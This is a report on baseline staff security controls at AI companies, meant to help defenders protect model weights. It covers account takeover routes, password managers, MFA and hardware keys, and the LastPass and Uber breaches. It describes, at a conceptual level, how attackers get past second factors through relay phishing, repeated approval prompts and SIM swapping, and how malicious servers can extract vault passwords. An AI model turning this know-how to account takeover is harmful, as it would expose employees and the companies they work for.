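# Baseline staff security controls at AI companies: password managers, hardware security keys, multifactor authentication, updates and mandatory training

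## What a staff account opens, and how accounts are taken over

Baseline staff security controls are the ordinary measures meant to keep outsiders from using employees' accounts and computers. They usually consist of password managers, logins that require more than a password, hardware security keys (small devices that prove who is logging in), checks that computers run current software, and mandatory security training. Banks and game studios buy the same products, but AI companies differ in what staff accounts give access to and in who tries to break into them.

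The most valuable single item is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. Its study (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. They need only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) and computers to run it on, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per 750 words, approximately. They can also run the model without the maker's monitoring or safeguards.

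### What one login reaches

An employee account at an AI company typically gives access to email, internal chat, shared documents, source code, records of experiments and, for technical staff, the cloud systems where they start machines and run jobs. Many companies put most of these behind single sign-on (SSO), a central login run by a service called an identity provider, which confirms the employee's identity to each of the other services. SSO lets the company set rules and shut off a departing employee's access in one place, but an attacker who gets through the central login can reach most of that employee's services.

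To log in, an employee presents a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a one-time code. Credentials fall into three kinds of authentication factor: something the person knows, something the person holds, and a bodily trait such as a fingerprint. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds, so a password plus a secret question does not qualify. After a successful login, the server gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so the employee doesn't have to log in again. The token is also a credential, and it is hard to protect because many servers treat anyone who presents a copy of it as already logged in.

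An account's security depends on the device used to log in as well as the person using it. A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings and updates the company controls and can inspect. A company that manages its devices can refuse logins from other devices, and it has some chance of noticing malicious software on the ones it manages.

Few staff need to copy a model's weights, and in one respect the weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them. They run to terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers. RAND points out that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people have to know it. A researcher's account with no access to the weights may therefore still give a competitor much of what it wants to learn, through chat threads, design documents and training code.

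Job titles are a poor guide to what an account can access. Experts told RAND about "break glass" access, which a few people hold for emergencies or legal compliance and which can include every relevant encryption key. These people may work in the legal department. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defences and some of the departments that hold it have little technical skill.

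### The routes to a takeover

Account takeover means that an outsider gains use of an employee's account. There are eight main ways to do this, and attackers often combine them.

- Attackers guess passwords by machine, or try passwords that have leaked from some other site. In 2012 hackers got at Dropbox users' credentials with a password that a Dropbox employee had reused and that had leaked from LinkedIn.
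- In phishing, an impostor tricks a person into giving up credentials or access, usually with a message that leads to a fake login page. Spearphishing is the same thing written for one particular victim.
- A relay attack is phishing in which the fake site passes the victim's password and one-time code to the real site as the victim types them, while the code is still valid.
- Some companies use an approval prompt on the employee's phone as the second factor. An attacker who already has the password can trigger prompt after prompt until the employee taps "yes" by mistake or out of weariness.
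- In phone-number hijacking, or SIM swapping, the attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and login codes sent by text message then arrive on the attacker's phone. One criminal ring took $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 Americans with this method.
- Malware on a device can record keystrokes or copy stored credentials. The attackers who breached LastPass, a maker of password managers, got a keystroke recorder onto an employee's personal computer through a flaw in media software. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.
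- An attacker can steal a session, by copying the token from a browser or catching it during a relay attack, and so avoid the login page altogether.
- An attacker can contact the company's own help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a phone, and talk the support staff into issuing a new password or second factor.

Almost any second factor stops an attacker who has only guessed a password. Most of the other routes exist because attackers have learned to get round second factors, and doing so is cheap. RAND cites a phishing service that can overcome MFA and reportedly rents for $400 a month. Attackers don't need to be highly organised either. Lapsus$, a loose group whose members included teenagers, used spearphishing and SIM swapping, among other tools, to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Okta, which is itself an identity provider.

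### From one account to the weights

An account takeover is usually the first step in a theft. Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025, when it first applied a stricter tier of safeguards to one of its Claude models. The paper lists six attack vectors against model weights and groups them by phase.

Four of the six vectors are ways to gain initial access. An attacker may compromise employees' devices; tamper with software or suppliers the company relies on; get in physically, by breaking into an office or coercing a member of staff; or attack internet-facing servers and cloud services. The fifth, privilege escalation, comes in the middle of the operation, when someone with limited access extends it towards more sensitive systems. The sixth is exfiltration, the removal of the data.

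Anthropic groups credential phishing under the first vector, with malware and stolen laptops. The fit is a little loose, because an attacker who relays a login or talks the help desk into a reset can work from their own computer and never touch the employee's device. Either way, the intruder gains the limited, legitimate-looking access from which privilege escalation starts.

Uber's 2022 breach shows the sequence. According to RAND, the attacker got in by spearphishing alone, using further deception to get past an authenticator app. The attacker then used the employee's credentials to reach Uber's portal for SentinelOne, a security product installed on company computers, and used the portal to run code on more machines and maintain access. Days later, the same person allegedly got into Rockstar Games in a similar way. The first two phases would look much the same at an AI company, although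 neither Uber nor Rockstar was guarding model weights.

The safeguards between a staff account and the model weights can vary. Anthropic requires a second person's approval for access to weights, so that one stolen account is less likely to expose them, and it has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights take up terabytes, copying them out under such a limit is slow. These measures do much less to protect chat logs and design documents, which are small and which staff open all day, so the security of that material depends far more on login controls.

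### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack everyone at once without choosing a target |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort, including capable groups for which this company is a low priority |
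| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The definitions are cautious. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and for an SL5 system, someone could plausibly claim the same. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could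 seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND puts most of the baseline staff controls in SL1 and SL2, so the baseline is aimed at opportunistic and criminal attackers and is only a first layer against states. SL2 is not meant to stop the best-organised criminals either. A state has many ways in that do not depend on a careless login. It can bribe an employee, place one, break into a building, or exploit software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, which works even against a fully updated laptop. Stolen credentials are one of the nine categories of attack that RAND lists, and strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Login controls also do not stop insiders from using their own accounts, and RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

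Another reason not to read the table too literally is that its classes assume attackers with more resources also have more skill, and AI may be weakening that link. In September 2026, the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop reported on an Anthropic study of how people had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers held over lone criminals. That is a strong claim based on what one company could see, and states still have more money, patience and people on the ground. But if it is even roughly right, some of the attackers against whom SL2 was enough in 2024 can now do things that RAND expected only from higher classes.

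### Who targets AI companies now

Reporting from late 2026 is mostly about China, which has repeatedly denied hacking. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June that hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters report of 5 December in The Jerusalem Post.

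The best-described recent attempt to steal logins targeted policy experts, not AI companies or their staff. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint followed a group it calls TA419 and links to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on military use of Claude. From July it posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to get the recipients' passwords. There were fewer than ten targets, and Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn about American policymaking rather than to steal technology. The case shows a group with suspected state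 ties relying on ordinary phishing, with an AI company's name as the bait.

AI companies seem at least as worried about the people they hire as about passwords. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November, which reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. An impostor who is hired receives a genuine account, and quite possibly a security key and a managed laptop.

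Some copying needs no staff account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that gathered billions of tokens (fragments of text) of output from American models to train their own. The firms got access as customers or through resellers. A staff account could still help with this kind of copying, since RAND observes that an attacker with an employee's credentials could reset the limits on how much a customer can query a model.

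How well the leading companies would hold up against a state is disputed, though less than it first appears. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as putting them "not even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to treat the rating as rough, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in May 2025, when it placed nation-state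 attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its new safeguards.

Baseline controls still help against states, because states use easy methods where they work. RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that state actors consistently exploit weak passwords. Operation Aurora, the theft of trade secrets from Google and other American companies that Google traced to China in 2010, began with targeted phishing. When such methods fail, a state has to use something scarcer, such as an undisclosed software flaw, and each use risks exposing a tool that could have served in several other operations.

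## Password managers

A password manager is a program that generates passwords, stores them and fills them in, so an employee has to remember only one. Companies with single sign-on still need a password manager, because staff have accounts with suppliers and other outside services that the central login does not cover. Many password managers are cloud-based, which means the vendor's server stores the encrypted passwords and sends them to whichever device the employee is using.

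### From master password to open vault

*Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, by Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, describes the design of the cloud-based password managers Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane. All three start from a master password and keep a user's passwords in an encrypted store called a vault.

An employee types the master password into the LastPass client on their own device. The client combines it with the employee's email address and derives a 256-bit encryption key using PBKDF2, a function that repeats the same calculation many times, by default 600,000. The repetition delays login by a moment, but it also slows down anyone trying to guess the master password, because they have to repeat the whole calculation for every guess.

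The client then puts the key through one more round and sends the result to the server, which compares it with the value it received at registration. This lets the server confirm that the employee knows the master password, but not recover the key. If the values match, the server sends the encrypted vault, and the client decrypts it on the device. In Bitwarden, the derived key unlocks a second, randomly generated key that protects the contents, so a user can change the master password without re-encrypting the whole vault. Vendors call such designs "zero-knowledge encryption", by which they mean they cannot read their customers' vaults.

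Once the vault is open, the manager can generate a random password for each new site and save it with the site's web address. On later visits, it offers to fill in the password only if the page's address matches the saved one.

### How long guessing takes

Random generation makes passwords stronger, and entropy measures how much stronger. A password picked at random from N equally likely possibilities has H = log₂ N bits of entropy, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. An attacker who tries them one by one needs about 2^(H−1) guesses on average, which takes 2^(H−1)/R seconds at R guesses per second.

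The guessing rate, R, depends on where the guessing happens. A site can block further attempts on its login page after a few failures, but it cannot limit guesses by an attacker who has stolen its password file. A well-run site stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that nobody can practically reverse. Before hashing, it mixes in a random value, called a salt, that differs from account to account. The thief therefore has to guess a password, hash it with the salt and compare the result with the stored hash. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, put the current rate of such attacks at many billions of hashes a second.

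Suppose a thief can make 10 billion guesses a second. An American keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possible 8-character passwords. A random one has about 53 bits of entropy, and the thief would guess it in about 4 days on average. A 60-bit password would take about 1.8 years, and one with 15 random characters, or about 99 bits, would take some 700 billion years. Few people want to memorise 15 random characters for every site, but with a password manager they are no harder to use than 8.

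The formula does not work for passwords that people make up, because some are much more likely than others. "Password1!" has ten characters from the same set of 95 and would have 66 bits of entropy if a machine had picked them at random, but it is one of the first passwords an attacker will try. NIST considers the entropy of passwords people choose too hard to estimate and bases its rules mainly on length.

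### Reuse and fake sites

Even a strong password is unsafe if it is used on two sites. An attacker who breaks into one site can get the full password, however long it is, if the site stores passwords without hashing them or if the attacker alters the login page to copy what visitors type. The attacker then needs only one guess at the other site. The 2012 Dropbox intrusion depended on a reused password that had leaked from LinkedIn. An employer can't control how well LinkedIn protects its passwords, but it can try to ensure that staff use a different password for every site, so that one leaked from LinkedIn doesn't open any work account. Scarlata and colleagues note that people often have hundreds of passwords, far too many to memorise if each is different.

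The address check gives some protection against phishing as well. A tired person may not notice that one letter in a web address is wrong, but the manager compares the two addresses exactly and offers nothing on the fake page. An employee who expects the usual prompt and doesn't get one has a reason to stop. They can still open the vault, copy the password and paste it into the fake page, and since autofill also fails on some genuine pages, people get used to doing this. NIST accordingly classes every password as not phishing-resistant and points out that phishing and keystroke recorders work as well on complex passwords as on simple ones. (Some managers also store passkeys, login credentials that a fake site cannot reuse.)

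How much of this benefit companies get depends on how staff use the product. NIST cites research showing that managers make people more likely to choose stronger passwords, particularly when the manager includes a generator. This finding about password strength is weak evidence of how much reuse falls, and weaker still of how many account takeovers a company avoids. Generators matter because a manager that only stores what people type will save the same weak password for many accounts. For the same reason, a company has to get staff to replace their old passwords after importing them.

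### The dispute over password rules

RAND and NIST, the two main sources of rules that an AI company might follow, disagree about passwords. For SL1, RAND describes ordinary practice: a minimum length, often 8 characters, and some required complexity, often a number and a mix of uppercase and lowercase letters. Its example rules for SL2 are at least 60 bits of entropy, a new password every several months, and no names or other personal details. NIST's 2025 guidelines prohibit login systems from requiring mixtures of character types or scheduled password changes. Systems that follow them must require at least 15 characters where the password is the only factor, or 8 where there is a second one, reject any password on a list of common and previously leaked ones, and let people use password managers.

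Requiring a mixture of character types makes random passwords harder to guess. At 10 billion guesses a second, finding a random password of 8 lowercase letters takes about 10 seconds on average, compared with 4 days for 8 characters from the full set. But people meet the requirement in predictable ways. NIST gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password" and picks "Password1" when required to include a capital letter and a number. Analyses of leaked passwords show that such rules help less than their designers expected. The rules also make passwords harder to remember.

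There is a better case for changing passwords regularly. If someone steals a password and nobody notices, the next change locks the thief out, though a thief who has had it for weeks has probably already used it. Regular changes also leave attackers less time to guess a password. Trying every 60-bit password at 10 billion a second takes about 3.7 years, so an attacker with a stolen password file has roughly a 7% chance of finding a given password within three months. But adding one more random character reduces that chance to below 0.1%, without making staff change their passwords every quarter.

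NIST wants forced password changes only when there is evidence of compromise. Its answers to frequently asked questions on its previous guidelines, reposted as *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, argue that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. People also tend to make the new password by altering the old one in some common way, and an attacker who has an old password can try the same alterations.

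The dispute over scheduled password changes matters much less when staff use a password manager. If software generates each password at random, the new one is unrelated to the old one, and scheduled changes do little harm or good. The dispute still matters for the few passwords that staff have to remember, above all the master password, and there NIST seems to have the better argument. RAND's 60-bit rule is also sensible, but a login system can't measure the entropy of something a person typed, so a company can be sure of meeting the rule only by having a machine generate the password.

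### The LastPass breach

A password manager puts all of an employee's passwords behind one master password. The LastPass breach of 2022 is the best-documented example of the risk this creates. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), fined the company and published an account of how the breach happened.

In August 2022 a hacker compromised the work laptop of a LastPass employee in Europe and got into the company's development environment. The hacker took encrypted company credentials that, once decrypted, would help open the backup database of customer data. LastPass thought the decryption keys were safe because they were stored elsewhere, in the vaults of four senior employees. According to *LastPass breach update* (2023), the attackers learned during the first intrusion where the keys were stored, so they knew which employees to target.

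The attackers targeted an engineer in the United States and used the unpatched media software to install a keystroke recorder on the engineer's personal computer. The recorder captured the master password as the engineer typed it after passing the MFA check, according to a LastPass statement quoted by SecurityWeek. The attackers got past MFA themselves with a cookie, a piece of browser data, that marked the device as trusted. The engineer had linked a personal vault and a business vault so that the same master password opened both. The business vault held an access key for LastPass's storage at Amazon and the decryption key for the backups. The attackers used these keys and what they had taken in the first intrusion to copy the database.

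LastPass notified customers of the second intrusion on 30 November 2022 and disclosed that the attackers had copies of encrypted vaults (Krebs on Security, 2023). The breach exposed data on 1,631,410 customers in Britain alone. Names, email addresses, phone numbers and the web addresses of saved sites were readable, but passwords were not. The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025) confirms that the most sensitive vault data stayed encrypted.

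It is less clear whether the stolen vaults have stayed encrypted. The ICO found no evidence that the hacker had decrypted any passwords, but a thief with a copy of a vault can guess the master password on their own machines, where neither LastPass nor a regulator would see the attempts. In 2023, Krebs on Security reported that experts feared criminals were doing this.

Attackers could plausibly crack a stolen LastPass vault if its master password was weak. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives LastPass's default at the time as 100,100 rounds of PBKDF2, which would slow an attacker from 10 billion guesses a second to roughly 100,000. At that speed, a random 8-character master password would take about a thousand years to guess on average, but one among the 10 billion that people are most likely to choose would be guessed within 28 hours. Changing the master password after a theft does not help,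 because the stolen copy still opens with the old one, so the customer has to change every password stored in the vault.

The ICO based its penalty of £1,228,283, reduced from a proposed £2,696,745, on two of LastPass's decisions about staff, not on its encryption. LastPass had let employees open their business accounts from personal devices and link their personal and business accounts under one master password. It did not finish issuing company-owned mobile devices to all employees until the end of 2024. The head of the ICO, John Edwards, still recommended password managers to businesses and the public. This seems right, since most companies without one would have weaker passwords and reuse them more.

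A key to the most valuable data was in a few people's vaults, which is the more worrying detail for an AI company. At SL2, RAND calls for companies to keep the keys to model weights in a key management system, a dedicated service that stores keys and controls their use. This provides much less protection if staff can copy such a key into their own vaults.

### Attacks on the server and the browser

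The LastPass hackers copied stored data. An attacker who controls a vendor's live servers can also send false replies to customers' devices. Scarlata and colleagues examined this threat and found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane, which together have more than 60 million users. They built working demonstrations and reported that most of the attacks let the attacker recover passwords.

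Several of the attacks exploit features that companies want. When an employee accepts an invitation to join their employer's shared space in Bitwarden, the client fetches from the server the employer's account recovery rules and its public key, which lets anyone encrypt data that only the holder of the matching private key can read. Scarlata and colleagues found that the client did not check whose public key it had received. Even if the invitation was genuine, an attacker-controlled server could turn recovery on and send the attacker's key, and the client would then encrypt the employee's vault key for the attacker. Because every member of a Bitwarden organisation holds its private key, compromising one employee's vault could expose all colleagues enrolled in recovery, and then members of any other organisation they belonged to.

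To show an icon beside each saved login, the LastPass client sent the site's address to an icon server. LastPass encrypted the fields of an entry separately, without tying each one to its place in the entry, so a malicious server could replace the encrypted address with the encrypted password. The client would then decrypt the password and send it in the icon request as if it were the address.

In both products, the server could also set the number of key derivation rounds the client used. Cutting Bitwarden's default to the minimum reduced the computation needed for each guess at the master password by a factor of 300,000. The 28 hours in the LastPass example would shrink to a couple of seconds.

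heise's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers* notes that the attacks require complete control of the vendor's servers, and that one vendor therefore rates the risk as medium to low. That is probably fair for most customers, and Scarlata and colleagues agree that attackers would not target most users this way. But they think higher-risk organisations could be in substantial danger, and a leading AI company that expects attention from intelligence services is surely one of these. Dashlane had told customers that attackers could not steal their information even if its servers were compromised.

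The vendors have fixed some of the problems. By the time the researchers finished their paper, Bitwarden had dealt with the invitation attack and three others. It had also set a minimum of 5,000 rounds, which still lets a malicious server reduce the work of guessing to 1/120 of the computation needed at the default. LastPass had closed the icon leak. Dashlane had blocked four of the six attacks on it by dropping an old encryption mode. It planned no fix for the other two, one of which gives a malicious server access to items that users share. A company can run its own Bitwarden server, but an attacker would then have to take over that server instead of the vendor's.

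Other attacks exploit the browser extension that fills in passwords. In clickjacking, which researchers demonstrated against several managers in 2025, a malicious page makes the manager's autofill prompt invisible and lines it up with something harmless, such as a cookie notice. A visitor who clicks to dismiss the notice unknowingly approves the autofill. The address check limits the damage because the manager has no login saved for a site the attacker owns, but it may still fill in data that isn't tied to a site, such as card details. To steal a work login, the attacker would usually need a flaw in the genuine site or control of a page under the same domain.

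### What company-wide deployment adds

If staff each pick their own password manager, the company can't see what they store or recover it. A business account gives administrators some control, mostly through shared vaults.

RAND prohibits password sharing under any circumstances, even at SL1, and individual accounts are better because they show who did what. But some outside services give a customer only one login, and staff will share it by chat message if they have nothing safer. A shared vault is safer because the client encrypts the entries with a common key and encrypts a copy of that key for each member. However, an attacker who gets into one member's vault can also read the shared entries. In the LastPass breach, the attackers exported the contents of shared folders along with the engineer's own business entries, according to the company's statement in SecurityWeek.

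When an employee leaves, an administrator can close their business account and remove them from the shared vaults, and the company keeps passwords it would otherwise have lost. The former employee may still remember shared passwords or have copies of them, so the company also has to change every one they could read, using the shared vaults as a list. It has to change keys for cloud services too, which people tend to overlook because nobody types them.

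Many business products can also let an administrator reset an employee's master password, so that forgetting it doesn't mean losing the vault for good. This makes the administrator's account a way into other people's vaults, so it needs stronger protection than an ordinary account.

Reuse reports show administrators which staff have the same password on several sites. The server cannot read the vaults, so the client has to compare the passwords on the employee's device and send back only the result. Some products also check for leaked credentials, and the ICO lists automatic checks for information exposed online among LastPass's features. Such reports cover only what is in the vault, so they miss an employee who memorizes one old password and uses it everywhere. Administrators should therefore also look for staff who have hardly anything saved in their accounts.

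## Text-message codes, authenticator apps and approval prompts

Password managers make passwords hard to guess, and a second factor can protect an account if an attacker gets the password anyway. Most companies use the employee's phone as the second factor because staff already carry one. The phone can receive a code by text message, generate a code in an app, or show a prompt to approve or deny a login.

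### How each method works

With text-message codes, the server texts a random code to the phone number on file once it receives the correct password. The employee types the code into the login page, and the server checks that it matches. A match shows only that someone can read messages sent to that phone number, not that they have the employee's phone.

An authenticator app calculates its codes, so nobody has to send them. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard method. When the employee sets up the app, the server gives it a random secret key, K, usually as a square barcode that the phone scans. From then on, the app and the server each count the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970 and put the count through the same calculation:

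T = ⌊seconds since 1 January 1970 / 30⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T))

HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message, here the count T, so that nobody without the key can predict the result or work out the key from it. Truncate shortens the output to a code a person can type, usually six digits. The app and the server have the same key and nearly the same time, so they get the same code even if the phone has no signal.

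People take a few seconds to type, so servers usually also accept the previous interval's code. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra interval, which means a code works for up to a minute. They also require the server to refuse a code it has already accepted. A blind guess has about a 2 in a million chance of success.

A correct code is therefore good evidence that someone had the key, or a device containing it, within the last minute, but it doesn't show where the employee typed the code. The code depends only on K and T, not on the web page's address, so it is the same on the genuine login page and on a copy. M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that a third party who obtains an unused code can use it until it expires. The server also keeps a copy of every employee's key, so a thief who took those copies could generate everyone's codes.

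With an approval prompt, the employee doesn't have to type a code. After someone enters the correct password, the server sends a request to an app on the employee's phone, and the employee taps "yes" or "no". The prompt can show the type and location of the device used for the login attempt.

### Google's measurements by type of attack

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared how well these methods worked against real hijackers. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof of identity, even from users who have not turned on MFA. The study covered requests from February to May 2018 in which the person or program logging in was almost certainly a hijacker: 300,000 to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who held stolen passwords, and 453 to attackers who had singled out one of 214 known victims.

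| Proof requested | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Approval prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

The margins are percentage points at 95% confidence. Authenticator codes did no better than text messages against phishers, as far as this sample can show. Approval prompts did better than text messages against both phishers and targeted attackers, and Doerfler and colleagues think this is because a prompt shows the victim details of the device and place the login is coming from. Text codes can also stay valid for hours or even days, and an attacker can hijack the phone number. (Hardware security keys stopped every attack in the study, though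 on a very small sample.)

The study defined "blocked" broadly, counting any attempt in which the hijacker failed to pass the request, including those where they gave up or asked for a different kind of proof. Phishers asked for a different kind of proof in response to 45% of approval prompts. Some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, and would have left no matter what Google asked for.

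The percentages also apply to single requests, but targeted attackers try repeatedly, and some in the study faced as many as 12 requests before giving up. If each attempt were independent, a text code that blocks 76% of attempts would stop only 44% of attackers who tried three times. Attempts are not independent, because a victim who spots the first fake message will probably be more careful with the second, but a persistent attacker still has better odds than the table suggests.

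These attackers can be cheap to hire. *New research* (2019), Google's summary of the study, describes criminal groups that offer to break into a single account for around $750 and keep trying for more than a month. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk, but senior researchers at a leading AI company are much more likely to face it than the average Gmail user.

Text messages were more convenient than prompts or app codes. Among people who had already turned on two-factor login, 82% of text-code requests ended in a successful login, compared with 76% for prompts and 75% for app codes. Users who had not enrolled and got an unexpected request passed only 45% of the time with texts and 35% with prompts, often because they gave up. A company that enrols staff in advance should see fewer of these failures.

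### Where the 99% figure comes from

Google studied mostly personal accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts that organisations give to their staff and others through Microsoft's identity service. Their main result is that MFA cuts the risk of compromise by 99.22%.

Microsoft couldn't inspect every account, so the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count people who hide their drug use. Specialists reviewed accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 1,525 compromises on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of the true total these confirmed cases made up, and scaled up accordingly. They estimated that 0.0079% of accounts with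 MFA had been compromised and 1.0071% of those without, which gives

1 − 0.0079/1.0071 = 99.22%.

Much of this result depends on the scaling. The confirmed cases differ by a factor of 10, but the estimated totals, about 59,000 and 7.1 million, differ by a factor of 120. An attacker who passed MFA and then behaved like the employee might never have triggered a review. MFA was also not assigned at random, and organisations that had turned it on probably took more care over security in general, so some of the benefit may come from their other precautions. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, but the figure is consistent with what Google found for bots.

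A second part of the study is more useful for judging a determined attack, because the attackers already had the password. Of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried the password. MFA failed in 1.44% of these cases. The failure rate was 1.66% for text messages, 0.99% for app codes and 0.97% for approval prompts.

### Why a targeted company should expect less

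An overall block rate is an average over whatever attacks happen to be common:

overall rate = Σ (share of attacks of type i) × (block rate for type i)

Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* gives Microsoft's estimate that more than 97% of attacks on identities consist of guessing passwords, either many against one account or a few common ones against many accounts. If a text-message code blocked all of these and 76% of the other 3%, as it did with targeted attacks in the Google study, it would block about 99.3% of the total. At a company that faced only targeted attacks, the same code would block 76%.

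A company has many employees, and an attacker may need only one of their accounts. If attackers have the passwords of 100 staff and MFA fails in 1.44% of cases, the chance that they get into at least one account is 1 − 0.9856¹⁰⁰, or about 77%, assuming the cases are independent.

More recent data have not changed this picture much. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. In its full report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) analysed a password-guessing campaign against 12.2 million accounts and found that only 1.5% of login attempts had the correct password and were then stopped by MFA. Microsoft blames low adoption of MFA. That may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it, because attackers who guess passwords rarely get as far as the second factor. Measuring adoption would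 require knowing how many attempts had the correct password and met no second factor.

Attackers can now buy ready-made relay attacks. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*, which covers the first quarter of 2026, Tycoon2FA has become one of the most widespread sellers since it appeared in August 2023. Google's data from 2018 and Microsoft's from 2022 both predate the service. In 2023, Microsoft's researchers recommended turning on any kind of MFA by default. Microsoft (2026) lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys, which both tie a login to the genuine site, among the best safeguards.

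### Relayed codes and hijacked numbers

A relay attack defeats one-time codes because the fake page forwards the code to the genuine site before the code expires. The genuine site then sends its session token to the attacker.

The two safeguards on time-based codes give little protection against an attacker who uses software to forward them. The server accepts each code only once, but the attacker is the first to use it. Shortening the 30-second interval would mostly inconvenience staff, since software can forward a code much faster than a person can type one.

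Approval prompts have the same weakness. The attacker's login triggers a real prompt just when the employee expects one. The prompt may show the wrong location, but the employee has to notice it, and an attacker can avoid the mismatch by logging in through a server in the right city. Device-code phishing doesn't need a fake page, because the victim approves the attacker's login on the genuine site.

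SIM swapping works only against codes sent to a phone number. An authenticator app keeps its key on the phone, so an attacker who moves the number to another SIM card doesn't get the app's codes. Attackers still use SIM swapping against companies. Microsoft reports that Octo Tempest, which it considers the most sophisticated ransomware group, uses it to reach privileged accounts. Employers have little defence except to stop using text-message codes, because the attacker has to fool someone at the phone company.

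### The Uber breach and number matching

An attacker who sends repeated approval prompts needs neither a fake page nor a hijacked phone number. The best-known case is the break-in at Uber in September 2022. RAND attributes it to spearphishing alone, but Uber's *Security update* (2022), published within days and before the investigation had finished, traces its start to malware on a contractor's personal device. The malware exposed the contractor's Uber password, which the attacker probably then bought on a criminal market.

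The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. At first the contractor didn't approve any, which kept the attacker out, but eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker used that account to get into several other employees' accounts, which gave the attacker elevated permissions on a number of tools, including Google's office software and the chat service Slack. The attacker announced the breach in a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed staff a graphic image.

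Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or altered its code, but the attacker did download internal Slack messages and information from a finance tool. This was a fairly lucky outcome for Uber, but the same theft at an AI company could have exposed research. To recover, Uber had to disable internal tools, replace the keys to many services, freeze its code and make employees log in again.

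With a simple approval prompt, an employee can approve a login they did not start. Number matching addresses this by displaying a short number, often two digits, on the login page, which the employee must enter in the app to approve the login. An employee who did not start the login doesn't see the number, so they can't approve it with a careless or exasperated tap. If Uber had required number matching, the contractor could not have let the attacker in just by accepting a request.

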